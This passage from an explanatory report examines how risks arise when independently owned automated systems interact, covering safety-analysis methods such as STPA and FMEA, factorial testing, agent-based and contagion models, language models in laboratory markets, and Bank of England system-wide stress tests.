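The contract's limits keep the line safe, but they also forbid some combinations the line could carry, such as 6 MW for one company and 2 MW for the other. The companies could negotiate new limits every evening, but they would then have to check the negotiation as well.

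Contracts fail in several other ways:

- Someone outside the contract uses the shared resource. If other customers draw 4 MW, two controllers that keep their 5 MW promises still overload the line.
- The promise covers the wrong thing, as the 50.2 Hz rule for German solar installations did.
- The promise does not determine the joint result. Limits on each employer's error rate, for example, do not settle how often all of them reject the same good applicant.
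- Nobody can check the promise. It is much harder to verify that an LLM agent will never reveal its owner's highest price than that a separate payment program will never spend more than $500.

Contracts therefore work best when they cover quantities that are easy to measure and combine, such as power, money or the gain of a feedback loop, and when someone controls who may join.

### Is inscrutability a choice?

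*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) argues that seeing inside an algorithmic system is not enough to understand and govern it. The paper describes ten limits of transparency, some technical and others concerning power. For example, a company can bury the important facts in a mass of documents, and exposing a harmful practice achieves little if nobody can make the company stop. Ananny and Crawford propose looking across a system as well as inside it, to examine the relations between its programs, people and institutions.

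Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, objects to treating any system as inherently impossible to understand. People build a system for a purpose and decide that it is good enough to use, so they can explain and defend that decision. Kroll regards failure to do so as bad engineering or even malpractice. Aircraft designers, for example, begin with properties that must always hold, such as that a pilot's control moves the right part of the wing, and design the aircraft so that they can verify those properties.

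The two positions overlap more than their titles suggest. Kroll also thinks disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a system. He wants companies to disclose a system's goals, the alternatives they rejected and the evidence that it works, and wants auditors to measure its effects. He accepts that mathematics limits what anyone can learn by analysing software, but argues that designers can avoid these limits by building systems that are easier to check.

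This reply is strong for a single system with one owner but weaker for the two charging companies, because neither designed the combination or can redesign it alone. Kroll argues that designers can still consult outside experts and constrain interactions they did not foresee, but this helps only if they know the other system exists.

Even so, the difficulty of understanding a whole network is sometimes a choice. Legislators can ban naked swaps, as the European Union did in 2011 for swaps on government debt, and the owner of a power line can require contracts before connecting a controller. In such cases, Kroll's argument applies to whoever sets the rules for joining. An open network where agents from unrelated companies meet may have nobody who sets those rules.

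### What disclosure does buy

Comparing published settings can reveal a danger that has not yet caused harm, such as the solar installations' shared threshold. Similarly, a list of suppliers can show that several lenders use the same model before an error in it affects the same borrower at all of them.

Published weights let outsiders run a large model on inputs that its owner never tried and connect it to other companies' models, even though nobody can read the model's behaviour directly from the weights. Analysts can sometimes also use published code to prove a limit on what a system can do. If a controller's code cannot request more than 4 MW, an analyst can rule out every joint state in which the controller requests more, provided that the installed version is the published one.

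Records of what systems did can be more valuable than their code. Eisen worked out the booksellers' pricing rules from public prices alone. Such records also help investigators establish who was responsible. When systems interact, the records need timestamps from a common clock and enough detail to reconstruct the order in which the systems acted.

Different people need different information. A grid operator may need each controller's limits and current load, while a driver needs to know only that the car will be charged by morning. Giving live data to the operator alone would let it prevent an overload without showing strangers when the driver is at home.

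## How can dangerous interactions be found before they happen?

Nobody can check every joint state of a large group of systems, even with access to all their code. Analysts can instead start from a harm they want to prevent and work backwards to the actions that could cause it. This can reveal that a dangerous interaction is possible, but estimating how likely it is takes measurement or simulation.

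### Why looking for broken parts is not enough

Two of the most common methods in safety engineering look for failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst lists how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. In fault tree analysis, the analyst starts with an accident and asks which events could cause it, alone or in combination.

An FMEA of one of the car-charging controllers might have entries such as "ignores a price update" and "draws more than 6 MW". It would have no entry for "works as specified", because that is not a failure. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) also points out that FMEA considers only one cause of an effect at a time, but it takes two controllers to cause the overload.

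A fault tree could include the overload as "company A charges at 2 a.m. and company B charges at 2 a.m." But an analyst who expects to find failures at the bottom of the tree has no reason to add that branch, and one who works for company A may not know that company B exists.

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes a similar case on Washington State car ferries. A local rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with its engine off. The moving ferries set off the devices, and the cars could not leave until enough tow trucks arrived. Slides from INCOSE, a professional society for systems engineers, call such scenarios "unsafe but not unreliable".

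According to Leveson and Thomas, analysing parts separately works if the parts operate independently, behave the same alone as together, form no feedback loops, and interact in ways the analyst can examine in pairs. The booksellers' programs formed a feedback loop, and testing the three 4 MW controllers in pairs would have missed their joint overload.

### Mapping who affects whom

An analyst can start with a simple table:

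1. Choose the loss to prevent. It should be something that happens to people or to a service, such as a power cut, and not a fault in a program.
2. Draw a boundary around everything that can contribute to the loss, whoever owns it.
3. List the systems inside the boundary and their owners. Include the people who approve or correct decisions.
4. Make a matrix with a row and a column for each system. In each cell, write how the row's system affects the column's system and through which channel.
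5. Mark any component that several systems share, and write down the delay on each connection.

Suppose a benefits office runs a program every night that scores claimants for signs of fraud. A score above 70 stops a claimant's payments until a caseworker reviews the case, which can take up to 42 days. Some claimants are also repaying a debt to a separate agency. The office deducts each monthly instalment from the benefit and sends it to the agency, whose program records a default when an instalment is 30 days late. The loss to prevent is that people entitled to benefits cannot pay for food or rent.

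| Effect of row on column | Fraud score | Payments (program and caseworkers) | Debt system | Claimant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud score (benefits office) | – | Orders a stop, same night | Nothing | Nothing |
| Payments (benefits office) | Corrects data after a review, up to 42 days | – | Passes on the instalment, or nothing during a stop | Pays the benefit, or nothing during a stop |
| Debt system (debt agency) | Reports a default, after 30 days | Requests the deduction | – | Adds charges, sends letters |
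| Claimant | Nothing | Sends documents for the review | Can pay directly, with savings | – |

The analyst then looks for paths that lead back to where they started. One runs from the fraud score to payments, then to the debt system, and back to the fraud score. For example, an outdated address raises a claimant's score from its usual 60 to 72, and the office stops the payments the day before an instalment is due. A month later, the debt system records a default. On day 42, a caseworker clears the claimant, corrects the address and restarts the payments. The score should now return to 60, but the default adds 15 points, making it 75. The next night, the program stops the payments again.

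The office met its deadline for the review, and the debt agency gave this claimant the same 30 days as everyone else. Someone can see the problem only by comparing the two delays. The matrix also shows that no message tells the debt agency why the instalment did not arrive. If both organisations take addresses from the same population register, the agency's warning letter will go to the old address too.

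### STPA, step by step

The matrix records connections but not what could go wrong with each one. To find that out, analysts can use the questions in System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004. STPA treats safety as a control problem, in which people and programs must keep a system within safe limits. It has four steps.

The analyst begins with the losses. It would be wise to add a second loss here, public money going to fraudulent claims, because otherwise never stopping a payment would look like a solution. The analyst then describes the hazards, which are states of the system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. One hazard is that a debt deadline runs out while the office is withholding the money. The analyst turns this hazard into a constraint that no debt deadline may run out while the office is withholding the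 money.

Next, the analyst draws the control structure, a diagram of who controls what. Down arrows are commands and up arrows are feedback. Each controller acts on a "process model" of the thing it controls. For a person this is a set of beliefs, and for a program it is usually stored data. The debt system's only feedback is the money it receives, so its data can mark an instalment as paid or unpaid but cannot show that the benefits office kept it.

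The third step is to look for unsafe control actions. Leveson and Thomas give four ways in which an action can be unsafe, and the analyst considers each of them for every action:

| How the action can be unsafe | The office stops a payment | The debt system records a default |
|---|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | A fraudulent claim continues | A debtor who could pay builds up large arrears |
| Taken when harmful | The claimant is entitled and has no other income | The office withheld the instalment |
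| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | The claimant has had no chance to explain the address | The office has not finished its review |
| Ended too soon or continued too long | The stop continues after the caseworker has cleared the claimant | The default stays on record after the debtor has paid |

Leveson and Thomas call these four categories provably complete. Their claim covers the ways a listed action can be unsafe, but not the list of controllers. An analyst who left out the debt system could fill in the whole middle column and still miss the loop.

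Finally, the analyst writes loss scenarios, which explain how the harm could happen. Some explain why a controller would take an unsafe action. For instance, the debt system records a default because it receives neither an instalment nor an explanation. Others explain why a safe action might have no effect. For example, a caseworker might lift the stop the day after the monthly payment run, leaving the claimant without money for another month.

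The scenarios can then serve as test cases. The two organisations could connect test copies of their systems, stop a fictitious claimant's payments for 42 days and see what happens to the debt record and the fraud score.

### Algorithms in Dutch social security

Segeren, van der Voort and Dobbe applied STPA to real organisations in *Systemic Risks of Algorithms in Social Welfare*. They studied the Dutch social security system while the country's data protection authority was setting up a new department to oversee algorithms. Segeren was a research intern at the authority and later joined the department. The background was the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the use of algorithms contributed to harming citizens.

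STPA normally covers one organisation or a few, so the researchers first did an actor analysis, using documents and expert interviews to map who was involved in the problem, what they wanted and what power they had. The actors included the two national agencies that pay benefits (UWV and SVB), ministries, supervisory authorities and interest groups. The researchers then drew control structures for each agency, and another that extended across organisations.

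The researchers identified six losses, such as citizens not using benefits they are entitled to or facing disproportionate investigations. They traced these losses to three hazards: flawed logic in the algorithms, flawed information, and citizens misunderstanding the algorithms' role. They then turned each hazard into a loss scenario.

The scenario about flawed information is closest to the benefits office example. A network called SUWInet connects the databases of several Dutch agencies. The agencies may define the same term differently or pass on wrong or outdated data, and a change in one database can automatically have effects elsewhere. Segeren and colleagues suggest common definitions and a map of how the systems and policies depend on one another.

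They also found causes that an analysis of the programs alone would have missed. Politicians had pushed agencies to link their data and to focus on efficiency and fraud. A narrow set of performance targets can make it harder for an agency to notice harm. The agencies also face conflicting demands to treat each citizen as an individual and to treat all citizens equally.

The study's breadth made it less precise. Segeren and colleagues did not derive specific safety constraints, partly because this was difficult for such a wide system. The hazards they identified are also very general. "Flawed information" would cover the benefits office example, but an engineer would need to know that a 42-day review clashes with a 30-day deadline to fix the problem. Because the evidence came from documents and interviews, the study also cannot show how often any of the scenarios occurs.

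### Scenarios about systems that do not exist yet

STPA needs at least a rough design to analyse. For systems that nobody has built, researchers can write scenarios, as Darius and colleagues did for an electricity grid and a welfare system.

They also developed a drawing notation called Agentology. Its structure diagrams use different symbols for people, predictable programs and unpredictable programs, and different lines for passing on information, communicating, and coordinating through a change in the environment. Its process diagrams show events in order, with dashed arrows for feedback.

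The smart-grid scenario covers AI agents in homes, in companies that pool many homes' electricity, in national grids and in cross-border trade. In one part, an optimistic forecast for renewable energy leads trading programs to buy electricity. The price rises, programs that follow trends buy more, and trade press reports of the rise attract further buyers. In another part, competing programs learn to raise their prices together. Darius and colleagues suggest that the two loops could reinforce each other, since a rising market gives the pricing programs a chance to charge more.

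The start of the buying loop is doubtful, because a forecast of plentiful renewable energy would normally lower electricity prices and give the programs a reason to sell. The scenario still holds, since the loop could just as well start with a forecast of scarcity. But the notation does not prevent such mistakes. Darius and colleagues acknowledge that it has a syntax but no semantics. It has rules for drawing a diagram, but none that a computer could use to work out what the diagram implies.

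The welfare scenario has six stages:

1. A program gives a citizen a high-risk label, based on data such as the neighbourhood.
2. Other agencies' programs receive the label without the data behind it and treat it as a fact.
3. Programs built on similar data reach the same conclusion, which looks like independent confirmation.
4. Agencies investigate the labelled people more and support them less.
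5. Some of these people apply for fewer benefits to avoid attention. The programs treat this as a sign that need has fallen, so budgets shrink.
6. Citizens lose trust in public institutions, and some withdraw from them.

The early stages of the scenario draw on SyRI, a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud. Authorities used it only in poor neighbourhoods and could pass its risk labels to other agencies. The later stages are an extrapolation. Darius and colleagues know of no welfare system that already uses interacting agents of this kind, and they do not claim that the scenario is inevitable.

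A long chain of plausible steps can also seem more likely than it is. If each of the five stages after the first had a 70% chance of following from the one before, the chance of reaching the last stage would be only 17% (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). The scenario is still useful because each link suggests something to check. For example, an agency that sees applications fall could find out whether people need less help or have become afraid to ask for it.

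### Where a search goes wrong

The most serious mistake is to draw the boundary too narrowly. Leveson and Thomas advise including the parts of a system that its designers have some control over. This makes sense for an aircraft, whose designers cannot change the weather. For the benefits office, following this advice could leave out the debt agency. The analyst might still consider the agency as part of the worst-case surroundings, but would have little reason to study its rules or notice that its records feed back into the fraud score.

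A wider boundary also has drawbacks. The control structures in the Dutch study became too complex to print in the article. One compromise is to map all the systems roughly, then apply STPA in detail only to the loops and shared components found in the map.

Owners may also withhold information. If the debt agency refuses to disclose its 30-day rule, the analyst can mark the connection as unknown and assume the worst, or try to infer the rule from what happens to debtors, as Eisen inferred the booksellers' rules from their prices. A public authority may be unable to demand the information either. At the time of the Dutch study, the new algorithm supervisor had no formal powers of its own, and no law required agencies to register their algorithms.

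Assuming the worst lengthens a list of hazards that may already be too long to use. A matrix of 20 systems has 380 cells to fill in (20 × 19). If 60 of them contain a control action, analysts must answer the four STPA questions for each, which makes 240 answers, and each unsafe action may have several causes.

In the version of FMEA that Sulaman and colleagues used, analysts rank failures by multiplying scores from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability. This ranking can be misleading because, when detectability scores are equal, a catastrophic but very unlikely failure (5 × 1) ranks the same as a very likely one with no impact (1 × 5).

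STPA deliberately leaves out probability because it is a worst-case method. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking results by the losses they could lead to, but this hardly helps when most results lead to the same loss, as in the benefits office. A guide from VTT, a Finnish research centre, treats prioritising the results as an extension of the basic method. Without probabilities, an analyst could start with loops, shared components and harms that are hard to reverse.

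The results also depend on who does the analysis. John Thomas, who co-wrote the handbook, has since proposed a more formal way to write loss scenarios. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) says it should help beginners who get stuck and let reviewers find gaps.

Another check is to have two analysts work separately and compare their lists. If one finds 20 hazards, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists, then the second analyst found half of the first one's hazards and may have found about half of all hazards. The total would then be about 30. Together the analysts have found 25, which leaves about five undiscovered. This estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and all hazards are equally easy to find. If neither analyst thinks of the debt agency, their lists may agree closely and both be incomplete.

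### Does STPA find more than older methods?

Leveson and Thomas write that in all the comparisons made, STPA found every scenario that the traditional methods found and many more, while taking much less time and money. Both helped develop the method, and they refer readers to presentations at workshops on STPA and its underlying theory for details. Two studies by other researchers had more mixed results.

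Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students use STPA, FMEA and fault trees on software that controls train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The students identified more distinct software safety requirements with STPA, but they needed more time. They found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand. The extra time may partly reflect the students' inexperience. The number of requirements is an imperfect measure, because a longer list may not prevent more accidents.

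Sulaman and colleagues compared FMEA and STPA on a system that warns drivers of a collision and brakes if they do not react. The two methods gave similar results. One reason may be that their FMEA covered software defects, faulty interfaces and signalling problems as well as broken parts. The analyses may also not have been independent, because Sulaman had already led the STPA analysis for an earlier study.

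These comparisons support using STPA alongside FMEA more than replacing FMEA with it. They do not show how well either method works when several owners are involved. All the systems were engineered products, and the students received design documents for each one, but an analyst at the benefits office might first have to find out that the debt system exists.

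## How can combined risk be measured?

STPA can show that stopping a claimant's benefit might lead to a recorded default and then a second stop, but not how often this happens or how many claimants it affects. To estimate those numbers, analysts can switch the systems on and off in combination, simulate a population of them, work out how failures spread from one system to the next, or ask the systems' owners what they would do in a crisis.

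### Switching systems on and off

A factorial test applies the interaction formula directly. The tester runs every combination of systems under the same conditions and measures the harm each time. Two systems give four combinations (neither, A alone, B alone and both), and each additional system doubles the number, so ten systems give 1,024.

The three controllers, A, B and C, each draw 4 MW from an otherwise empty 10 MW line. Of the eight on/off combinations, only the one with all three on overloads the line, by 2 MW. The interaction effect of A and B is therefore zero when C is off and 2 MW when C is on. The three-way effect is the difference between the two, 2 MW.

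Testers can save time by leaving some combinations out. With ten systems, they might run none of them, each one alone, and each of the 45 pairs, which takes 56 tests. These tests measure the interaction effect of every pair, but testers have to assume that larger groups add nothing. One more test, with all ten systems on, partially checks that assumption. If the harm differs from what the single and pair results predict, at least one larger group has an interaction effect of its own. For the three controllers, the predicted overload is zero, but the overload with all three on is 2 MW. A match between prediction and result is weaker evidence that larger groups add nothing, because the effects of a harmful group and a helpful one can cancel out.

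Engineers often prefer a fractional factorial design, which tests a balanced fraction of all the combinations. For the three controllers, one balanced half consists of the tests with an even number switched on: none, A and B, A and C, and B and C. All four pass. The other half consists of each controller alone and all three together. This half reveals the overload, but its results would be the same if B and C together could overload the line without A.

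For ten systems, a well-chosen set of 128 tests can separate all the single and pair effects from one another. The tester still has to assume that three-way effects are small, because they distort the estimates for pairs. The 128-test plan gives more precise estimates than the 56-test plan. If random noise in each test has a standard deviation of 1 MW, an interaction effect calculated from four tests has a standard deviation of 2 MW. Using all 128 results for each estimate reduces that to about 0.35 MW.

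If the question is only whether some pair is dangerous, six tests can cover ten systems. One test measures the background harm with every system off. Across the other five, each system is on in a different set of three tests, and there are exactly ten such sets. Any two systems run together at least once, because two sets of three tests chosen from five must overlap. But each of these five tests has six systems on, so a failure leaves 15 suspect pairs, and 30 of the 120 possible groups of three systems never all run together.

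All these designs require someone who can switch every system off or who has working copies of them. Nobody can randomly switch competing sellers' systems on and off in a live market. The German petrol stations came close to a natural factorial test because the number of adopters varied between local markets, but the stations chose whether to adopt. A factorial test also covers only the conditions in which it is run, so tests on mild nights will miss an overload that happens only on very cold nights.

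### Simulating a population

When nobody can run the real systems together, an agent-based model may take their place. Such a model gives each participant its own rule of behaviour and calculates what the population does. For electric cars, a modeller would proceed roughly like this:

1. Decide who takes part and what each participant can observe. A household's charging program might see tomorrow's prices and the car's battery level.
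2. Write a rule for each participant, such as "charge in the cheapest hours before 7 a.m."
3. Write rules for the surroundings, including the line's limit and how the price responds to demand.
4. Set the order in which everyone acts, then run the model many times with different random events.

Calibration means choosing a model's unknown numbers so that its results match records. Suppose the line's peak load was 8 MW and the model produces only 6 MW. The modeller could assume that more drivers plug in every night, or that each car charges faster. Either change can reproduce the 8 MW, but the two versions may produce different results for a new tariff. Records of individual cars would help to distinguish them.

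A fair test of a model uses data left out of its calibration, preferably from different conditions. For example, a modeller could calibrate a model on winter nights and test it on summer data, or on the weeks after a change in tariffs. The modeller should also vary the assumptions. In Hirth's simulation of German households, whether a large new peak appeared depended on a single assumption about whether the price responds to charging.

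Even a perfect match with records from ordinary days is weak evidence that a model will be accurate on unusual days. Before the German refit, a model could have matched the records of every ordinary day while leaving out the rule that switched solar installations off at 50.2 Hz.

The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building an agent-based model to study language models as investors. BIS announced the work in *Project Logos* on 4 June 2026. In the simulated market, some portfolio managers follow fixed rules and others are language-model agents. The researchers plan to compare how the two kinds interpret information, divide their money among investments and respond to constraints. They also want to find out which conditions make the managers' decisions more or less correlated.

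This simulation could improve on the market simulations by Ross and colleagues, in which the only other traders bought and sold at random. The BIS page lists the project as ongoing and reports no findings, and Business Quarter's description of the Bank of England's November assessment mentions only the project's purpose. Any results will also need to be combined with evidence on how much real money such agents manage and which models they use.

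### Can language models stand in for human traders?

A model of a mixed market must simulate people as well as programs. Experiments with people are expensive, so some researchers have proposed using language models in place of human participants. Two laboratory-market studies from 2025 tested how well this works.

*LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) uses a market known for producing bubbles. Each trader begins with four shares and 100 units of cash. A share pays a dividend of 0.4 or 1 each round, with equal probability, and cash earns 5% interest. The average dividend of 0.7 is 5% of 14, so a share is worth 14. The experimenters also buy back every share for 14 after round 30. The value never changes, and a trader who understands the instructions can work it out.

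The researchers ran markets of 20 identical copies of one language model, and compared them with 19 markets of people. The middle column below is the square root of the study's mean squared error, which turns it back into units of price:

| Traders | Typical distance from the true value of 14 | Price pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | Close to the true value |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | Close to the true value |
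| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | Too low, then a recovery |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | Small bubble, then a fall below 14 |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | Bubble and crash |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | Steady rise without a crash |
| People, average price | 20.7 | Large bubbles |

Henning and colleagues conclude that language models generally behave like textbook rational investors and should not stand in for people. The second conclusion has better support than the first. All six models stayed much closer to the true value than people did, but the researchers classed two as rational, three as resembling human markets, and one as erratic. When they put all six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs and formed a bubble in the third. Three runs are too few to estimate how often bubbles form.

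del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, were more hopeful. They repeated an earlier experiment in which six people forecast a price for 50 rounds and their average forecast determined the actual price. In one version, higher forecasts raised the price, as in a speculative market:

price = (20/21) × (average forecast + 3) + a small random amount

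In the other version, higher forecasts lowered the price, as when farmers expect a good price and grow too much:

price = (20/21) × (123 − average forecast) + a small random amount

A forecast of 60 produces a price of about 60 in both versions. If everyone forecasts the last price, the loop gain is 20/21, or about 0.95, so errors shrink slowly. In the second version, the errors also change sign every round, so the price swings above and below 60.

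People in the second version usually settled near 60 within ten rounds. GPT-4 took 10–15 rounds and GPT-3.5 took about 25. In the first version, people followed trends, and their prices swung widely, sometimes until the end. GPT-3.5 produced similar but slower swings, while GPT-4 soon settled slightly above 60. The models reproduced the broad difference between the two kinds of market.

That success depended on how many rounds of its own earlier answers the model could reread. GPT-4 settled in both versions when it could reread at least three rounds, but in neither when it could reread only one, even though it always had the full price history. One GPT-3.5 bubble turned when an agent wrote that the price would rise further but then entered a forecast 2.50 euros below its previous one. Random variation in the model's output seems to have ended that bubble, so a simulated crash can look realistic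 without having a realistic cause.

Both studies found less variety among language models than among people. A simulation that uses copies of a model to represent people may therefore overstate how often people act alike and produce too few bubbles. Rules fitted to human panics may likewise fail to describe LLM agents. In *Ex Machina*, replacing programs that learned by trial and error with a language model changed whether investors left a sound fund. To learn how LLM agents trade, a modeller should simulate the model version and settings that traders use. The models in the two laboratory studies date from 2024 or earlier, so their prices are not a forecast of what current models would do.

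### Counting how failures spread

A contagion model asks how far one failure will travel. The central number is R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. Epidemiologists use the same idea for infections. One failure causes R others on average, those cause R² more, and so on. If R is below 1, the expected total, including the original failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

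| R | Expected total failures |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 5 |
| 0.90 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 20 |
| 0.99 | 100 |

If an analyst estimates R at 0.90 when it is really 0.95, the estimate is about 5% too low, but the true expected total is twice the estimated total.

Estimating R that precisely takes a lot of data. Suppose an analyst has records of 100 failures, which directly caused 90 others. If the number caused by each failure follows a Poisson distribution (a standard model for random counts), the 95% range for R runs from about 0.71 to 1.09. At the lower end, one failure leads to a total of about 3.5. At the upper end, R is above 1 and the formula no longer applies, because a cascade may continue until no systems are left to fail. Narrowing the range to 0.025 on either side of the estimate would take nearly 6,000 recorded failures, and few operators have that many.

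Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. With R at 0.90 and the same kind of random variation, 41% of cascades end with the first failure, yet the standard deviation of the total is 30, three times the average. An operator who has seen several small cascades can't conclude that large ones are unlikely.

R must be weighted by how likely each system is to fail next. Suppose 90% of the systems in a network each cause an average of 0.5 further failures, and the other 10% are hubs that each cause an average of 5. The plain average is 0.95, which suggests that failures will die out. But failures reach hubs more often because hubs have more connections. If hubs make up 30% of the systems that fail next, R is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 5 = 1.85, which is above 1, so failures can keep spreading.

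The records must also show what caused each failure. When the Virginia data centres disconnected from the grid together in 2024, they were all reacting to the same voltage dips. If 50 systems fail for a shared reason and an analyst treats one failure as the cause of the other 49, the estimate of R is 49/50, or 0.98, even though no failure caused another.

Several well-known models of financial networks build on this reasoning. The Eisenberg–Noe model (2001) follows losses along known debts and calculates what each bank can ultimately pay. The Gai–Kapadia model (2010) uses a random network in which a bank fails when its losses on loans to failed banks exceed its capital. In this model, extra connections can make widespread failure less likely but more extensive when it happens. DebtRank (2012), by Battiston and colleagues, allows distress to spread before any bank defaults and estimates how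 much of the network's total value is affected.

These models need data on who owes what to whom, which R leaves out. This detail matters when losses combine. For example, a bank may survive the failure of either of two borrowers but not of both, and an R measured from single failures would not include that bank's failure.

### Testing a whole financial system

Ordinary stress tests estimate whether each bank could survive a given shock. They normally hold the shock fixed, although the banks' own reactions could make it worse. The Bank of England (2024) tried to include those reactions in what it calls the first system-wide exercise of its kind. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds.

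The exercise went through these steps:

1. The Bank gathered data on the firms' investments and wrote a scenario in which political tensions cause a market shock that lasts ten working days. It gave the firms a daily account of events and the paths of about 40 prices and other market measures.
2. Each firm reported what it would lose, how much cash it would need, and what it would buy, sell or stop lending.
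3. The Bank added up the answers, adjusted them for firms outside the exercise, and compared what firms expected of one another.
4. It then made the scenario harsher to reflect the firms' combined reactions. Corporate bonds lost more value, and short-term loans secured on government bonds became harder to get.
5. The firms reconsidered their answers in these new conditions.

Firms other than banks had to meet about £94 billion in margin calls, which are demands for cash or collateral to cover possible losses. Many expected to take out more secured loans from banks, but the banks said they would generally not lend more at the start of the shock. Each plan might have looked sound on its own, and the conflict appeared only when the Bank compared the answers.

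The market for British government bonds coped, partly because firms held larger reserves than in earlier crises. The market for sterling corporate bonds did not cope, as so many firms wanted to sell quickly that prices had to fall sharply to attract buyers. Some sellers were pension schemes that needed cash for funds they had invested in, so one firm's attempt to become safer put pressure on others.

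A simulation that stops after two rounds of reactions captures only part of a strong feedback loop. Suppose each round causes another R times as large. The first two rounds then account for 1 − R² of the total effect, which is 75% if R is 0.5 but only 19% if R is 0.9. The Bank's exercise included a second round and tested how sensitive some results were, but it did not repeat the process until the answers stopped changing.

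The Bank acknowledges other limits. Firms reported what they expected to do, but they might act differently in a real crisis. Large firms were over-represented. The results also depended on the investments that firms held on 31 October 2023. Hedge funds then lent more through loans secured on British government bonds than they borrowed, but during 2024 they became large net borrowers. The Bank therefore treats the results as evidence about behaviour and interactions, not as a forecast of losses.

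### The Bank's plans for AI

In April 2026, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank was using scenarios and simulations to study AI, including whether trading agents might herd and deepen a sell-off, CNA reports. According to The Insider's *Банк Англии смоделировал обвал рынков из-за скоординированного поведения ИИ-агентов*, the Bank will use the scenario work in its wider stress testing, including system-wide exercises.

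The firmest plans concern cyberattacks and service failures. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026) calls for more attention to disruption that hits many firms at once or spreads through shared technology suppliers. In October, an industry group simulated the loss of a global cloud provider. Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026) reports that the Bank's 2027 operational resilience test will include a scenario involving the most advanced AI models. Financial authorities also plan a separate exercise in December 2026 to practise coordinating their response to several such incidents at once.

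These exercises test whether firms can restore payments and other services, not whether trading agents would all sell together. A system-wide market exercise could test that, but Claims Journal's *Bank of England Considers Stress Testing AI's Effect on the Financial Sector* (2026) cites people familiar with the matter who said in October that AI was one option for the next exercise and that nobody had decided. The current exercise covers private markets, such as lending done outside banks and stock exchanges, and should finish in 2027. It includes a fall in the value of AI companies, but that is a shock to investors and doesn't test how AI agents behave.

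AI agents could make one part of such an exercise more reliable. Human traders can only guess what they would do in a crisis, but a firm can give its agent the scenario and record its orders. The firm could repeat this many times to see how much the orders vary, then feed the combined orders of all firms back into prices. The result would still depend on how closely the information in the test resembled what the agent receives in a real market. How much the agent may do without approval would also matter. Business Quarter reports that in the British survey of October 2026, 46% of firms that answered in full had agents that could act within set restrictions, and 22% had agents with conditional autonomy.

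### How many quiet runs are enough?

A system that passes every test run may still fail later. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. This equals 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n runs without a failure, an analyst can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n.

After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes 30,000 runs without a failure, or about 47,000 runs if one failure occurs. With about 250 trading days in a year, 30,000 days of market data would cover 120 years.

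Testing more combinations of systems requires more runs. Ten systems form 45 pairs, and showing that each pair fails less than once in 10,000 runs would take 30,000 runs per pair, or 1.35 million in total. Testing all 1,024 combinations would take about 31 million. That many runs may be possible in a simulation, but the resulting bound on the failure rate would apply only to the simulated world, and more runs would not correct a wrong assumption about how people or programs respond.

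Simulation runs may also be less independent than they look. Suppose an analyst simulates 30,000 nights of car charging using weather records from only 300 real nights. If weather largely determines whether the line overloads, the simulation provides evidence closer to that of 300 independent runs than 30,000, and the upper bound on the overload probability is closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

Analysts can use fewer simulation runs if they know which conditions are dangerous. If an overload is possible only on the coldest 1% of nights, they can simulate those nights alone. No overload in 300 independent cold nights means a rate of at most 1% on such nights, and so at most one in 10,000 over all nights (1% of 1%). This method assumes that all other nights are safe and that very cold nights will remain as rare as they have been. A map of the feedback loops and shared components can help justify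 the first assumption. Weather records support the second, but less well if the climate is changing.

### When a new system arrives

The 3/n bound applies only while the systems and their surroundings stay the same. Suppose two 4 MW controllers have shared the 10 MW line for 1,000 nights without an overload, which gives a bound of 0.3% a night. A third company then connects another 4 MW controller. The bound no longer applies, because the records, though accurate, cover only two controllers. The line overloads on the first night that all three choose the same hour.

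The mix of systems in finance is changing quickly. Lewis Silkin reports that generative AI makes up 56% of the AI systems in the 2026 British survey, while foundation models made up 17% of reported uses in 2024. The categories differ, so the figures do not give an exact growth rate. Even so, records from before 2024 can contain little evidence about how large numbers of language-model systems behave together in a crisis.

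Risk can also change while the programs stay the same, as it did in the Flash Crash when buyers became scarce. Positions can shift within weeks. According to the Bank of England, hedge funds' net borrowing against British government bonds had fallen about 40% from £100 billion by mid-April 2026. By late June it had risen again to about £85 billion. An estimate of R made in mid-April might therefore be wrong for late June.

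When a new system is introduced, testers can still use some earlier results. If they have already tested ten systems alone and in pairs, adding an eleventh requires 11 more tests, one of the new system alone and one with each of the others. Starting again would take 66. Reusing the earlier results works only if the ten existing systems keep behaving as they did before, and systems that learn from the market may adapt to the new one within days.

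## What reduces combined risk, and who answers for it?

Reducing combined risk does not require a precise estimate of it. Some remedies interrupt a feedback loop after it starts, and others keep systems from all acting or making errors at the same time. Each has drawbacks, and a few can cause the kind of harm they are meant to prevent.

### Pausing a market

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses or limits activity across a whole market or network when some measure, such as a price, crosses a threshold. It works without anyone knowing which systems caused the trouble. In the Flash Crash, a five-second pause in E-mini trading came just before prices recovered. The American rule for halting the whole stock market was not triggered that day, because it required a fall of at least 10% and the Dow fell by about 9%.

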